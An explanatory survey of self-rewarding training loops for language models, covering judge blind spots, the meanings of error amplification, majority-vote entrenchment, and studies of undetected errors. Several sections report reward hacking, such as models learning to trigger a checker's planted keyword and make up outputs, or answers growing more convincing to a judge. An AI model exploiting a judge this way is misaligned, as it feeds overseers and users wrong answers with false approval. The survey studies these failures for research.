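# Self-Rewarding Training Loops and the Errors Their Judge Cannot See

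## How a self-rewarding loop works and what its judge can miss

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further on feedback about its answers, so that good answers become more likely. That feedback has mostly come from outside the model, from human raters, an answer key, or a separate "reward model" that imitates human ratings. Such feedback is expensive, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that it becomes harder to get as models approach or pass human expertise in a field.

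In a self-rewarding loop, a model produces answers, judges them, trains on its own judgments instead of outside feedback, and repeats the process with the updated model. Answers that the judge recognises as wrong earn nothing, but any wrong answer it mistakes for a right one earns the same reward as a right answer. Researchers disagree about whether such errors grow, persist, or fade over the iterations. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "amplify" has at least four meanings in this literature.

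### One iteration

The name "self-rewarding" comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024). Before starting the loop, they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written responses to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. They kept only the grading examples that agreed with human rankings, so human judgement shaped the first judge.

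1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the seed data.
2. The current model samples four different responses to each prompt.
3. The same model, now under instructions to act as a judge, grades each response from 0 to 5. Grades vary from run to run, so it grades each response three times and the average counts.
4. The response with the highest grade becomes the preferred one of a pair and the response with the lowest grade the rejected one. Ties drop out.
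5. Training on these pairs updates the model, and the updated model does both the answering and the judging in the next iteration.

The first pass yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, after which the experiment stopped. Because the same weights generate and judge the responses, the judge changes whenever the model does. Yuan and colleagues hoped the judge would also improve, and reported that it did.

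The update in step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, it minimises

−log σ( τ [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ a fixed reference copy, σ the logistic function and τ a constant. In words: the preferred response must gain probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where the reference copy had them. Many later loops use reinforcement learning instead. The model samples answers, each answer receives a number as its reward, and the update shifts the weights in the direction that raises the average reward.

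In the original design, each training pair records only which response the judge graded higher, so if all four responses are wrong, the one with the best grade still enters training as the response to imitate. The grading instructions award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for whether the response is true. The closest wording is a phrase about "expert knowledge" in the fifth criterion. This omission is defensible for open-ended chat but much less so for arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking, where the score rises but quality doesn't, could occur in their loop.

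### Four kinds of self-judgement

In the most literal kind of self-reward, the model is prompted to grade its own answers, as in Yuan's loop. Where questions have definite answers, the grade is often just "correct" or "incorrect". In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studies what he calls a reference-free judge, which sees the question and an answer but has no correct answer to compare it with.

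A majority vote needs no grading prompt. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025), the model answers the same problem 64 times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most frequent one serves as the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The model's confidence can also be the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word depart from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, averages this over the response, and rewards responses with a high average. He and colleagues class both votes and confidence as "intrinsic" rewards, because both draw only on what the model already tends to produce. Training on either concentrates probability on the answers the model already favours, an effect they call *sharpening*.

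The fourth kind, self-written tests, looks least like self-judgement. The model writes a task together with a program or a set of tests, an interpreter independent of the model runs the code, and the output decides which answers earn a reward. But *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) points out that an executor computes what code does and does not decide what the code should do. Suppose the model reads "at most 10" as "below 10". The program it writes to count items that cost at most 10 will leave out every item that costs exactly 10, and the interpreter will return the wrong count without raising an error. The answer key therefore still depends on the model's understanding of the task. An *outside anchor*, by contrast, is a check whose verdict does not depend on the judge's view of the answer, such as a key that someone else wrote.

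### Counting what gets through

If 40 of 100 answers are wrong and a judge accepts 10 of those 40, the error rate q is 0.40. The false acceptance rate f, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 10/40, or 0.25. The undetected error, q × f = 0.10, is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. The judge can also reject right answers, and the share of right answers it rejects is the false rejection rate m. Zhou calls f the "false-positive rate", and *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) calls it the "blind-spot rate".

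The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right. Accepted answers consist of right ones that survive, (1 − q)(1 − m), and wrong ones that slip through, q × f. Subtracting the share of right answers, 1 − q, leaves the identity that Zhou uses:

gap = q × f − (1 − q) × m.

If the judge in the example accepts all 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, it accepts 70 when only 60 are right, a gap of 10 points. If it also rejects 10 of the right answers, it accepts 60 in total, 10 of them wrong, and the gap is zero. A large gap is therefore proof of undetected errors, but a small one doesn't rule them out, because false rejections can cancel out false acceptances.

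Of these quantities, only the acceptance rate can be measured from inside a loop. To measure the others, Zhou, and Rajput and colleagues, both chose mathematics problems with known solutions. They kept the solutions away from the judge and out of the training, and used them only to audit. No such answer key exists in a real deployment, and if one did, developers would train on it.

A *blind spot* is a class of cases on which the judge's verdict is systematically wrong. Unless stated otherwise, the term refers here to wrong answers that the judge accepts. Some false acceptances are only noise, as when a judge wavers on a hard case and accepts a wrong answer on one run in three, and such noise shrinks with repetition. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise for majority votes. With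 two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a single sample is right. As samples are added, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially towards zero if ρ is above one half and rises towards one if ρ is below one half. At ρ = 0.4, a vote of three picks the wrong answer about 65% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time, so the larger vote is more consistent but more often wrong. When the wrong answer wins, the vote rewards every sample with that answer and rejects every sample with the right one.

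### Why a judge has blind spots

A judge can miss an error because it lacks the evidence needed to detect it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and answers that it cannot determine the cost from them. The answer reads as fluent and properly cautious, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage contains a price range per square foot. A more intelligent judge would not have caught the error from the answer alone, since the error is a mismatch between the answer and the passages. Kumar and colleagues note that standard judge templates have no place for things like the instructions the judged system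 was meant to follow, so a judge can lack evidence simply because its template leaves it out.

A judge may also have all the information it needs but lack the ability to use it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) finds that judges struggle to grade answers to questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with human graders looks high. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a judge picked the better of two responses 88% of the time on queries where it had repaired the answer on its own, but 72% of the time where it had failed to. False beliefs, such as the misreading of "at most", are also failures of this kind. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model answers and judges, so its verdicts tend to be least reliable on the questions it gets wrong, and its average accuracy as a judge will make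 its f look better than it is.

A judge can also accept a wrong solution to a problem it could have solved, because seeing the answer sways it. Zhou argues that a reference-free judge scores how plausible an answer looks, and that seeing the answer pulls the judge's own working towards it. To distinguish this from inability, Zhou has the judge solve the question on its own and accept only answers that match. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so its f cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. For example, if a judge solves 90% of the questions alone, independent checking would let through at most 10% of the wrong answers. If it lets through 60% when it sees them first, inability cannot account for the other 50 points. The remedy is *answer-first judging*, which makes the judge commit to its own answer before it may use the one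 it is grading. This would not fix the house-cost error, where the judge needs the passages.

### What "amplify" can mean

In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted 10 of those. If training turns the 30 rejected errors into right answers and changes nothing else, the same 10 errors remain, but their share of all errors rises from 25% to 100%. This rise in the undetected share of the remaining errors is called *concentration*. Rajput and colleagues describe the mechanism as a selection process that removes the errors a verifier can detect and keeps the rest.

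The model improved from 60 right answers to 90 without exposing its users to more undetected errors. But the loop has no errors left that its judge can detect. If the judge also accepts all the right answers, it now approves all 100, and another iteration has no rejected answer to learn from. The example also favors the loop in one respect. Rajput and colleagues' basic version trains only on corrections to rejected answers, so the accepted errors never enter training, whereas a self-rewarding loop rewards them.

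*Rising acceptance*, the second meaning of amplification, is an increase in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. This share is f, which concentration also raises by removing errors that the judge catches. Under rising acceptance, wrong answers that would have failed now pass, either because the model has learned to make them more convincing or because the judge has become more lenient. Zhou separates these two causes by grading later answers with a frozen copy of the original judge, so that any increase must come from the answers. To show which kind of amplification it found, a paper has to report the number of wrong answers as well as f.

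*Growth* means that undetected errors increase as a share of all answers, so q × f goes up. This meaning matters most to someone who relies on the output, because q × f is the chance that any given answer is wrong and has the judge's approval. Growth occurs if the judge accepts a larger share of errors (f rises) while the number of errors stays the same. It can also occur with f unchanged, if the model gets worse and makes errors more often.

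| Out of 100 answers | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | Share of errors undetected (f) | Share of all answers undetected (q × f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 25% | 10% |
| Concentration alone | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Rising acceptance, equally many errors | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Growth with f unchanged | 60 | 15 | 25% | 15% |

The fourth meaning, *spread*, does not show up in such a table, because it concerns questions on which the loop never trained. When a judge accepts one wrong date, the model may learn that date, but it may also learn a habit that it applies to every question of that kind. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is built on this difference between a verdict about a single answer and a belief about a kind of question. Its main example is a false rejection, in which the judge rejects right answers about the capitals of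 former states. Spread can therefore do harm even where f is zero. Detecting it requires new questions sorted by kind, since an average over all of them can stay level while one category collapses.

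## The case that the loop amplifies undetected errors

People who say that a self-rewarding loop amplifies its judge's mistakes usually mean that the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted goes up. The strongest form of the argument has four premises.

1. The reward depends only on the judge's verdict.
2. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore earns the same reward as a right one.
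3. Training makes rewarded answers more likely.
4. The next judge inherits the change, because it runs on the weights that training has just altered.

If all four hold, each iteration starts with more accepted errors than the last and a judge no better at catching them. Selection alone would cause this, even if the model never tried to deceive its judge.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The worry about amplified errors is much older than self-rewarding loops. Methods that train a model on cheap, imperfect labels date from at least 1963. A model that trains on its own guesses can become more confident in the wrong ones as well as the right ones, which Rajput and colleagues identify as the classic "confirmation bias" of such training. By 2022 Anthropic, DeepMind and Google Brain were all working on ways to train language models on model-written feedback, and people in AI safety warned that this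 could magnify the original model's existing flaws. This was still a conjecture, and experiments had so far found more benefit than harm.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported early measurements of repeated self-revision, though not of training. At each step, six language models each criticised their latest text, rewrote it, and kept the rewrite only if they scored it higher. The paper defined *self-bias* as a model's average score for its own text minus the true score. For translations from Yoruba, a human annotator graded 50 examples before the first revision and after the tenth, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations got no measurably better.

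One Yoruba sentence describes mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 reversed the meaning in its translation, describing four rats without diabetes that had developed it. After two rewrites, the error remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 had raised the score it gave the translation from −11 to a perfect 0.

These experiments did not change any model weights, so they show how a biased judge selects texts but not how it affects training. Part of the rise in self-bias also comes from the rule for keeping rewrites. Under that rule, a model's score for its current text can never fall, so if the text's quality stays the same, self-bias rises whenever the score does.

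### Does the reward depend only on the verdict?

In a self-rewarding loop, the judge's scores are almost by definition the only training signal. The main exception is a penalty that many training methods add for drifting from a reference model, and that penalty does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

The premise also implies that the harm should come from the judge's verdicts, and Zhou tested this with a control. He replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match against the answer key and kept the algorithm and data the same. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy then stopped growing.

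Falling accuracy alone would be weaker evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lin in which a model's coding accuracy climbed and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward actually checked the code. Unstable optimisation was enough to explain the collapse, without any misjudged answers. An experiment meant to support the argument therefore has to count the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

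### Which accepted errors does training favour?

With a yes-or-no verdict, an accepted error and a right answer do earn the same reward. But the size and direction of the update depend on comparisons. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, samples several answers to one question and credits each answer with

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

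If the judge accepts six answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73, regardless of which are correct. If it accepts all eight, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Zhou's loop has the same property because it trains on pairs, each with one answer that the judge accepted and one that it rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, points out that GRPO raises the success rate under any yes-or-no reward. GRPO will therefore amplify whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

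So the third premise needs an amendment. Training favours answers that pass more often than the average answer to the same question, and answers with an accepted error may not. *Reward Blindness* (2026) gives an example from models that translate questions into database queries and are rewarded based on the query's output. Some mistakes do not change the output, so queries with and without them pass equally often. In simulated GRPO training, these mistakes stayed at their initial rate.

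Other errors do become more common. Suppose that of 100 sampled answers to one question, 60 are right, 10 are wrong in a way the judge always accepts, and 30 are wrong in a way it always rejects. If training removes the rejected answers and keeps the accepted ones in proportion, right answers rise from 60% to 60/70, or 86%. Undetected errors also rise, from 10% to 10/70, or 14%, an increase of more than two fifths. In general, the final share of undetected errors is their initial share, q × f, divided by the judge's initial acceptance rate.

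Everything in this calculation turns on the word "always". Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, assume instead that the judge errs at random: any wrong answer passes with probability f and any right one with probability 1 − m, afresh each time. Writing J for the difference, (1 − m) − f, they derive for GRPO in its simplest form

dq/dt = −η (J/σ) q² (1 − q)²,

where q is the share of wrong answers to a question, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive. Wrong answers therefore die out if right ones pass more often (J > 0) and take over if right ones pass less often (J < 0). In the example above f is 0.25 and m is zero, so J is 0.75. If the judge accepted a random quarter of the wrong answers, instead of the same quarter every time, the same false acceptance rate would end in no errors at all.

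Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems while flipping verdicts at random. A judge that accepted every right program and 70% of the wrong ones still raised accuracy slightly, from about 13% to 14.6%. A judge with J = −0.1 drove accuracy almost to zero.

Their analysis also casts doubt on the assumption that accepted answers keep their proportions. They find that without a penalty for drift, the right answer that starts out most common replaces the other right answers. The mathematics depends only on the rewards, so the same should happen among all accepted answers, right or wrong. If each group in the example counts as a single answer, the 60 right ones would eventually replace the 10 accepted errors. An accepted error that started out more common than the right answer would instead replace the right answer.

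A blind spot is a systematic error, not a random one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created artificial blind spots by training models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that was correct except for one planted fault. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts mostly just delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, by Gupta and Joshi's account, against 86% with a clean checker. The model began its answers with that word but still mostly did the arithmetic. When the word was "python", accuracy ended below 1%, because the model learned to write Python-like code and then make up the output. A word that worked only half the time had no such effect.

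In another run, the checker accepted near misses. Its false acceptance rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, after which almost every answer passed and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's initial error rate does not predict the outcome, since a checker that at first accepts very few wrong answers can still cause total collapse. The outcome depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger the checker's fault and whether doing so interferes with solving the problem.

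This is good evidence for the amended premise, but it isn't evidence about inheritance, because the checker was a separate program whose rules never changed.

### Why a model with many errors is the most exposed

Suppose a harder question draws 5 right answers, the same 10 accepted errors and 85 rejected errors. If training again keeps the accepted answers in proportion, undetected errors end up as 10/15, or 67%, of the answers, compared with 14% on the easier question. The judge accepts 10 errors at the start on both questions, but on the harder one training has far more rejected answers to replace, and most of the accepted answers are wrong.

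Zhou's identity for the judge–truth gap, q × f − (1 − q) × m, turns this into a general limit. False rejections can only lower the gap, and f cannot exceed 1. Hence

gap ≤ q × f ≤ q.

A judge can overrate a model only by accepting wrong answers, so it can overstate the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. That limit is 80 percentage points for a model that is wrong 80% of the time, but only 10 for a model that is wrong 10% of the time. Zhou's runs came close to the limit where the model was mostly wrong and stayed well below it where the model was mostly right.

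The upper bound has a weakness as a forecast because it depends on the current error rate, q, while Zhou uses the rate from before training. He can do so because accuracy barely changed in his runs. If the loop also makes the model less accurate, q rises and so does the bound.

### What the next judge inherits

Inheritance is the least certain of the four premises when the judge works from a grading prompt. Shared weights guarantee that the judge changes, but it could improve, as Yuan and colleagues hoped.

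The argument requires only that the judge not learn to catch an error faster than training spreads it. Zhou's frozen copy of the original judge accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training than before, so the answers had become more convincing. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement that makes this premise plausible, in which a reference-free judge's false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers got stronger. But that comparison did not follow a single model through training, and in a self-rewarding loop the judge might get stronger too.

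Under majority voting, the model's own distribution of answers serves as the judge, so any change in the answers also changes the judge.

### How a majority vote entrenches a wrong answer

He and colleagues worked out where this leads. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to some question. In each round, training looks for a new model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ πₖ),

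where πₖ is the model at the start of the round, KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales everything to sum to one. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability gains a factor α = e^(1/β). The others have a reward of 0 and gain nothing. After rescaling,

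p′ = αp / (αp + 1 − p), and therefore p′/(1 − p′) = α × p/(1 − p).

If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant factor α, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and starts at 40%, the right answer starts at 35%, and α is 2. Over three rounds, the odds of the wrong answer go from 2:3 to 4:3, 8:3 and 16:3.

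| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

The right answer began only five points behind. Had it started with the 40%, the same arithmetic would have carried it to 84%.

This result is consistent with Rad and colleagues' finding that errors die out under any judge that is better than chance, once J is calculated separately for each question. J is 1 where the majority is right, because the vote makes no mistakes, but negative where the majority is wrong, because the vote rejects every right answer and m is 1. A judge can therefore have a clearly positive average J across a dataset and still push the model towards the wrong answer on a sizeable minority of the questions.

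He and colleagues' theorem is that p converges to 1 if the same answer wins the vote in every round (a stable majority) and every round raises p (effective learning). The proof needs slightly more than a rise in p, because each update must cover at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the round's optimum. If updates cover the whole distance and α is 2, the total probability of all other answers eventually halves each round. He and colleagues train for a single step per round, which is slower. If each update covered a tenth of the distance, that probability would shrink by only about 5% a round.

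A stable majority is a reasonable assumption when the vote is large. With 1,024 samples per problem, the leading answer never changed on the four problems that He and colleagues checked. But their ordinary training uses eight samples, and in a vote that small, a correct answer with a 35% share will often beat a wrong one with 40%. Training then rewards the correct answer in that round, so chance early in training can determine which of two similarly common answers becomes dominant.

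The compounding also depends on updating πₖ along with the model. If the penalty always compared the model with the original one, the factor α would apply only once, and the wrong answer would go from 40% to 57% and stay there. Rad and colleagues find the same when they add such a fixed penalty to their equation. The share of wrong answers settles below 100%, though when J is negative it settles above the reference model's share.

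Finally, the theorem treats each question separately, as if the model kept separate probabilities for each one. A real network uses the same weights for all questions, so an update that entrenches a wrong answer to one also affects its answers to others. The proof does not show whether those other answers become more or less accurate.

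## The case that undetected errors persist without growing

The argument for amplification depends on accepted errors entering training and earning a reward. Rajput and colleagues instead consider a loop in which training corrects only the answers that the judge rejects. Nothing in this loop makes accepted errors more or less common, so undetected error should end up about where it began, at q₀ × f₀, where the subscript zeros mark values from before training. They call this a conservation law, but they state it as a conjecture and prove it only in a simplified model.

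The setting is a cascade designed to save money. A cheap "student" model answers every query, and a judge, usually a more expensive model, checks the answer. The user receives the answer if the judge accepts it. Otherwise, a teacher model, often the same one as the judge, writes a replacement. The student then trains on the replacements, so that it should need the teacher less often in the next round. The corrections therefore come from an outside model, which a purely self-rewarding loop doesn't have. A second version is closer to self-reward because it also trains the student on its own accepted answers.

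What matters to the user is *delivered error*, the share of the answers they receive that are wrong. It equals q × f plus the teacher's errors on the rejected queries.

### Repair and recycling

Undetected error can fall or rise from its starting level. It may fall if corrections teach the student something general that also fixes errors the judge missed. It can rise when accepted answers are reused as training data, because the student learns to repeat the errors in them.

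Rajput and colleagues put both forces into a linear model. Let d be the share of answers that are wrong and rejected, and b the share that are wrong and accepted. One round of training changes them to

d′ = (1 − c) d,

b′ = b − γ (d − d′) + α b,

where c is the fraction of detected errors that training corrects, γ the undetected error repaired for each unit of detected error corrected, and α the strength of recycling. Without recycling, total repair cannot exceed γ × d₀, because the student has only d₀ of detected error to correct. Undetected error then settles at q₀ × f₀ − γ × d₀, or exactly at q₀ × f₀ if nothing carries over.

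Recycling has no such limit. Take the earlier example of 30 detected and 10 undetected errors in 100 answers, and suppose that each round corrects half of the detected errors (c = 0.5), with γ = 0.1. Without recycling, the 10 undetected errors fall towards 7. With recycling at α = 0.05, they fall to 8.7 after two rounds, then rise past 10 in the seventh. They rise because repair shrinks as the detected errors run out, while recycling still adds 5% to the undetected errors every round.

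Taken literally, the equation implies that undetected error grows forever, so Rajput and colleagues apply it only to a limited number of rounds. If recycling weakens as fewer errors remain to reinforce, undetected error instead rises and then levels off. In either case, the model predicts that undetected error persists without growing only in a loop that trains on corrections alone. In a loop that rewards its accepted answers, the same equations predict growth unless repair is fast enough to offset it. Chauhan and colleagues, the same three researchers, nevertheless liken the errors that survive in a cascade to those that survive when a model trains without outside labels.

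### The synthetic comparison

To see which force is stronger, Rajput and colleagues built a small artificial task in which the student reliably improves. The student, a simple statistical classifier, sorts inputs into ten classes. The judge is a stronger classifier with a built-in blind region that covers 70% of the inputs. It accepts every answer inside this region, but elsewhere accepts only answers that match its own. The teacher always supplies the true class. Each loop ran for eight rounds, with 20 random seeds.

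| Loop | Student's answers that are wrong | Delivered error | Judge's estimate of delivered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.8% | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| Corrections plus recycled answers | 35.6% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| Corrections only | 30.4% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Perfect judge, training on all answers | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |

Both imperfect-judge loops that trained the student finished below the starting level of 33.4%, although recycling finished 4.7 points higher than corrections alone. The absolute rise that Rajput and colleagues had thought possible did not appear, but eight rounds may be too few to rule it out, because undetected error in their equations can fall before it rises.

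Despite the zero in the last row, the student still got a quarter of the answers wrong, and the perfect judge sent each of those to the teacher. If no teacher had been available, users would have received them. Another control, also with a perfect judge, trained the student only on its wrong answers and left it wrong 28.3% of the time. The blind region and the smaller training set it caused thus made the student only 2.1 points worse. Most of the harm to users came from the judge letting errors through rather than from worse training.

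Training on corrections alone reduced undetected errors by 8.5 points and detected errors by about 5, a surprisingly strong repair given that training targeted only the detected ones. Rajput and colleagues estimate γ, the amount of undetected error repaired per correction, at 0.83, but they assume that all the detected errors disappeared. About half remained, so γ was roughly twice their estimate. Detected errors still fell faster relative to their starting level, so errors became mildly more concentrated among those the judge missed, whose share rose from 76% to 82%.

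The positive floor is weak evidence. Rajput and colleagues concede that some error remains in the blind region almost by arithmetic, because the region never contributes a correction. Their finding that delivered error ended higher when they enlarged the region is weak evidence for the same reason. The amount of repair was not built in, but it depends on a student that generalises unusually easily. The region also stays fixed, whereas a real judge's blind spots depend on the answers it sees and can move as the student changes. A student that learned to steer its errors into the blind spot would break the assumption behind the conservation law.

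### A different resting place

Undetected error could also settle at a level that depends little on where it started. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model generates data, an outside judge discards what looks implausible, and the model retrains on the rest. The mathematical analysis covers linear regression, where the task is to estimate a set of unknown coefficients. The judge has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point if it is close enough to the value calculated from that estimate.

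Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges to the centre of the judge's beliefs. A stricter judge changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. Early rounds can improve the model because filtering removes noise, but the error that remains is the judge's own bias. A model that starts closer to the truth than its judge will therefore end up worse.

The two theories reach different conclusions because their loops train on different data. The corrective loop learns from rejected answers and leaves accepted ones unchanged, while Yi and colleagues' loop learns only from accepted data, as a self-rewarding loop largely does. However, Yi and colleagues use a fixed, external judge. If the judge changed along with the model, the model would have no fixed point to converge to.

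### What happened with real models

Rajput and colleagues also ran the corrective loop on language models, using school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. On 300 held-out problems, delivered error as measured by the judge was about 3% in every round, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

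An untrained copy of the student stayed near 13%, so the loop made matters worse, and this result is not the predicted floor. Fine-tuning on the hardest problems, with solutions in another model's style, raised the student's own error rate. Rajput and colleagues tried two student sizes, with teachers from OpenAI and from the student's own model family, and every combination failed this way. In the worst cases the student lost the expected answer format and got everything wrong.

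They never observed the floor on a real model, because that would take a loop that improves its student. The rise in delivered error doesn't support the argument for amplification either, since the accepted errors never entered training. The run used a single seed, so the path from round to round could differ in another run. But the gap between 3% and at least 14% is too large to be explained by the seed, and it is the paper's firmest result.

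### Why the judge's own figures miss the error

The user receives answers that the judge has already accepted, plus replacements from the teacher. Asking the same judge to grade this mixture mostly repeats its earlier verdicts, so the resulting error estimate can be uninformative. In the synthetic study, the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so it can never reject a student answer that has reached the user. The teacher is never wrong. The 4.6% estimate must therefore consist entirely of correct replacements that the judge rejected by mistake, and it includes none of the 24.9% of answers that were actually wrong.

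The raw acceptance rate is more informative, but it mixes three unknowns, as a rearrangement of Zhou's identity makes plain:

acceptance rate = f + (1 − m − f) × (1 − q).

If the judge accepts every right answer, a 70% acceptance rate could come from a model that is right 60% of the time and a judge that accepts a quarter of its errors, or from a model that is right 40% of the time and a judge that accepts half of them. A loop that moved from the first state to the second would lose 20 percentage points of accuracy with no change in its acceptance rate.

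Even with f and m constant, the acceptance rate understates changes in accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its acceptance rate overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%. If accuracy falls by 20 points, the acceptance rate falls by only 12.

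Lee and colleagues recover the true accuracy by turning the formula round:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

This correction works if the judge is better than chance and someone has measured f and m on human-labeled answers. In a training loop, the model's errors change from round to round, and f can change with them, so the correction would need fresh labels on the current model's answers.

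Misleading internal figures also appear outside language models. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that train robot arms and driving software, and compared each loop's own judge with an independent evaluation. In one robot round, the judge accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts. In 10 of 45 driving rounds, the loop reported progress where the independent evaluation found a decline. Judging errors were only part of the cause in the driving rounds. Some policies had improved on the loop's own test scenes but drove worse in a city they had never seen, so a judge that made no errors on those scenes would still have approved them.

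### Persistence when accepted errors do earn a reward

The closest evidence for persistence in a real model comes from training with weak software tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. Any program that passed its task's original tests, about three per task, earned the full reward. A second set of about 100 tests per task exposed many of the wrong programs that had passed. People wrote the original tests in advance and never changed them, so this was not a self-rewarding loop. But wrong programs that passed were fully rewarded, unlike accepted errors in the corrective cascade.

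Over 400 training steps and five seeds, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the extra tests were faulty. Zhang's audit confirmed that about 48% of the failing programs were wrong, and that subset didn't grow either. He then trained two other small models for 800 steps, using a test for growth that he had fixed in advance, and again found no growth. For one of these models, the test would have missed a rise of four points more often than not.

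Training had an opportunity to spread the errors. In 12% to 14% of the groups of sampled programs where at least one passed, every passing program was wrong, so the whole reward went to wrong code. Yet the models did not settle on a trick. On the task where the most wrong code passed over the run, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs. The untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

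Zhang measures undetected errors as a share of the *accepted* programs, so his measure can stay flat while q × f grows if more programs pass. In the earlier example, where training removed only the rejected answers, undetected errors rose from 10% to 14% of all answers but stayed at 14% of accepted answers. In one of the 800-step experiments, accepted errors did rise as a share of all programs, by about 0.16 points per 100 steps on one estimate, though another estimate was consistent with no rise. Most of that rise came early, while the overall pass rate was also climbing.

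Zhang's result fits a pattern in Gupta and Joshi's review. Systematic errors that a model cannot learn to trigger, unlike the planted "python" keyword, reduce accuracy gradually or do only bounded damage. Small models writing short programs may have been too weak to find a trigger, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

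## The case that wrong self-given labels cancel out or fade

Undetected errors might also become rarer without an outside check. Some researchers expect the judge to improve along with the model and start catching errors it used to accept. Others argue that repeated rounds of training reduce the faults of a poor starting model, or that wrong labels push the model's weights in so many directions that their effects cancel out.

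### A judge that improves with the model

Grading an answer involves following instructions, so Yuan and colleagues reason that a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at grading. It would then give itself better training data and improve again, in "a kind of virtuous circle". To check, they had each version of their model grade human-written responses that people had already ranked, and counted how often it ranked two responses in the same order as the people did.

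The judge's agreement with human rankings was 78.7% before the loop's first round, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. This rise is notable because hardly any of the loop's training pairs resembled grading. But it is small next to the earlier jump from 65.1% to 78.7%, which came from training on grading examples that agreed with human rankings, and the test covered only about 190 prompts.

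Agreement on an average pair is also a poor guide to the responses with top grades, which matter most to the loop. When the judge gave a response full marks, people had ranked it best 41.5% of the time before the loop and 43.2% after two rounds. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school-level maths problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. The training prompts were mostly about other things, so these drops are weak evidence of harm, but they show that a judge can agree more with people while the model it trains gets more answers wrong.

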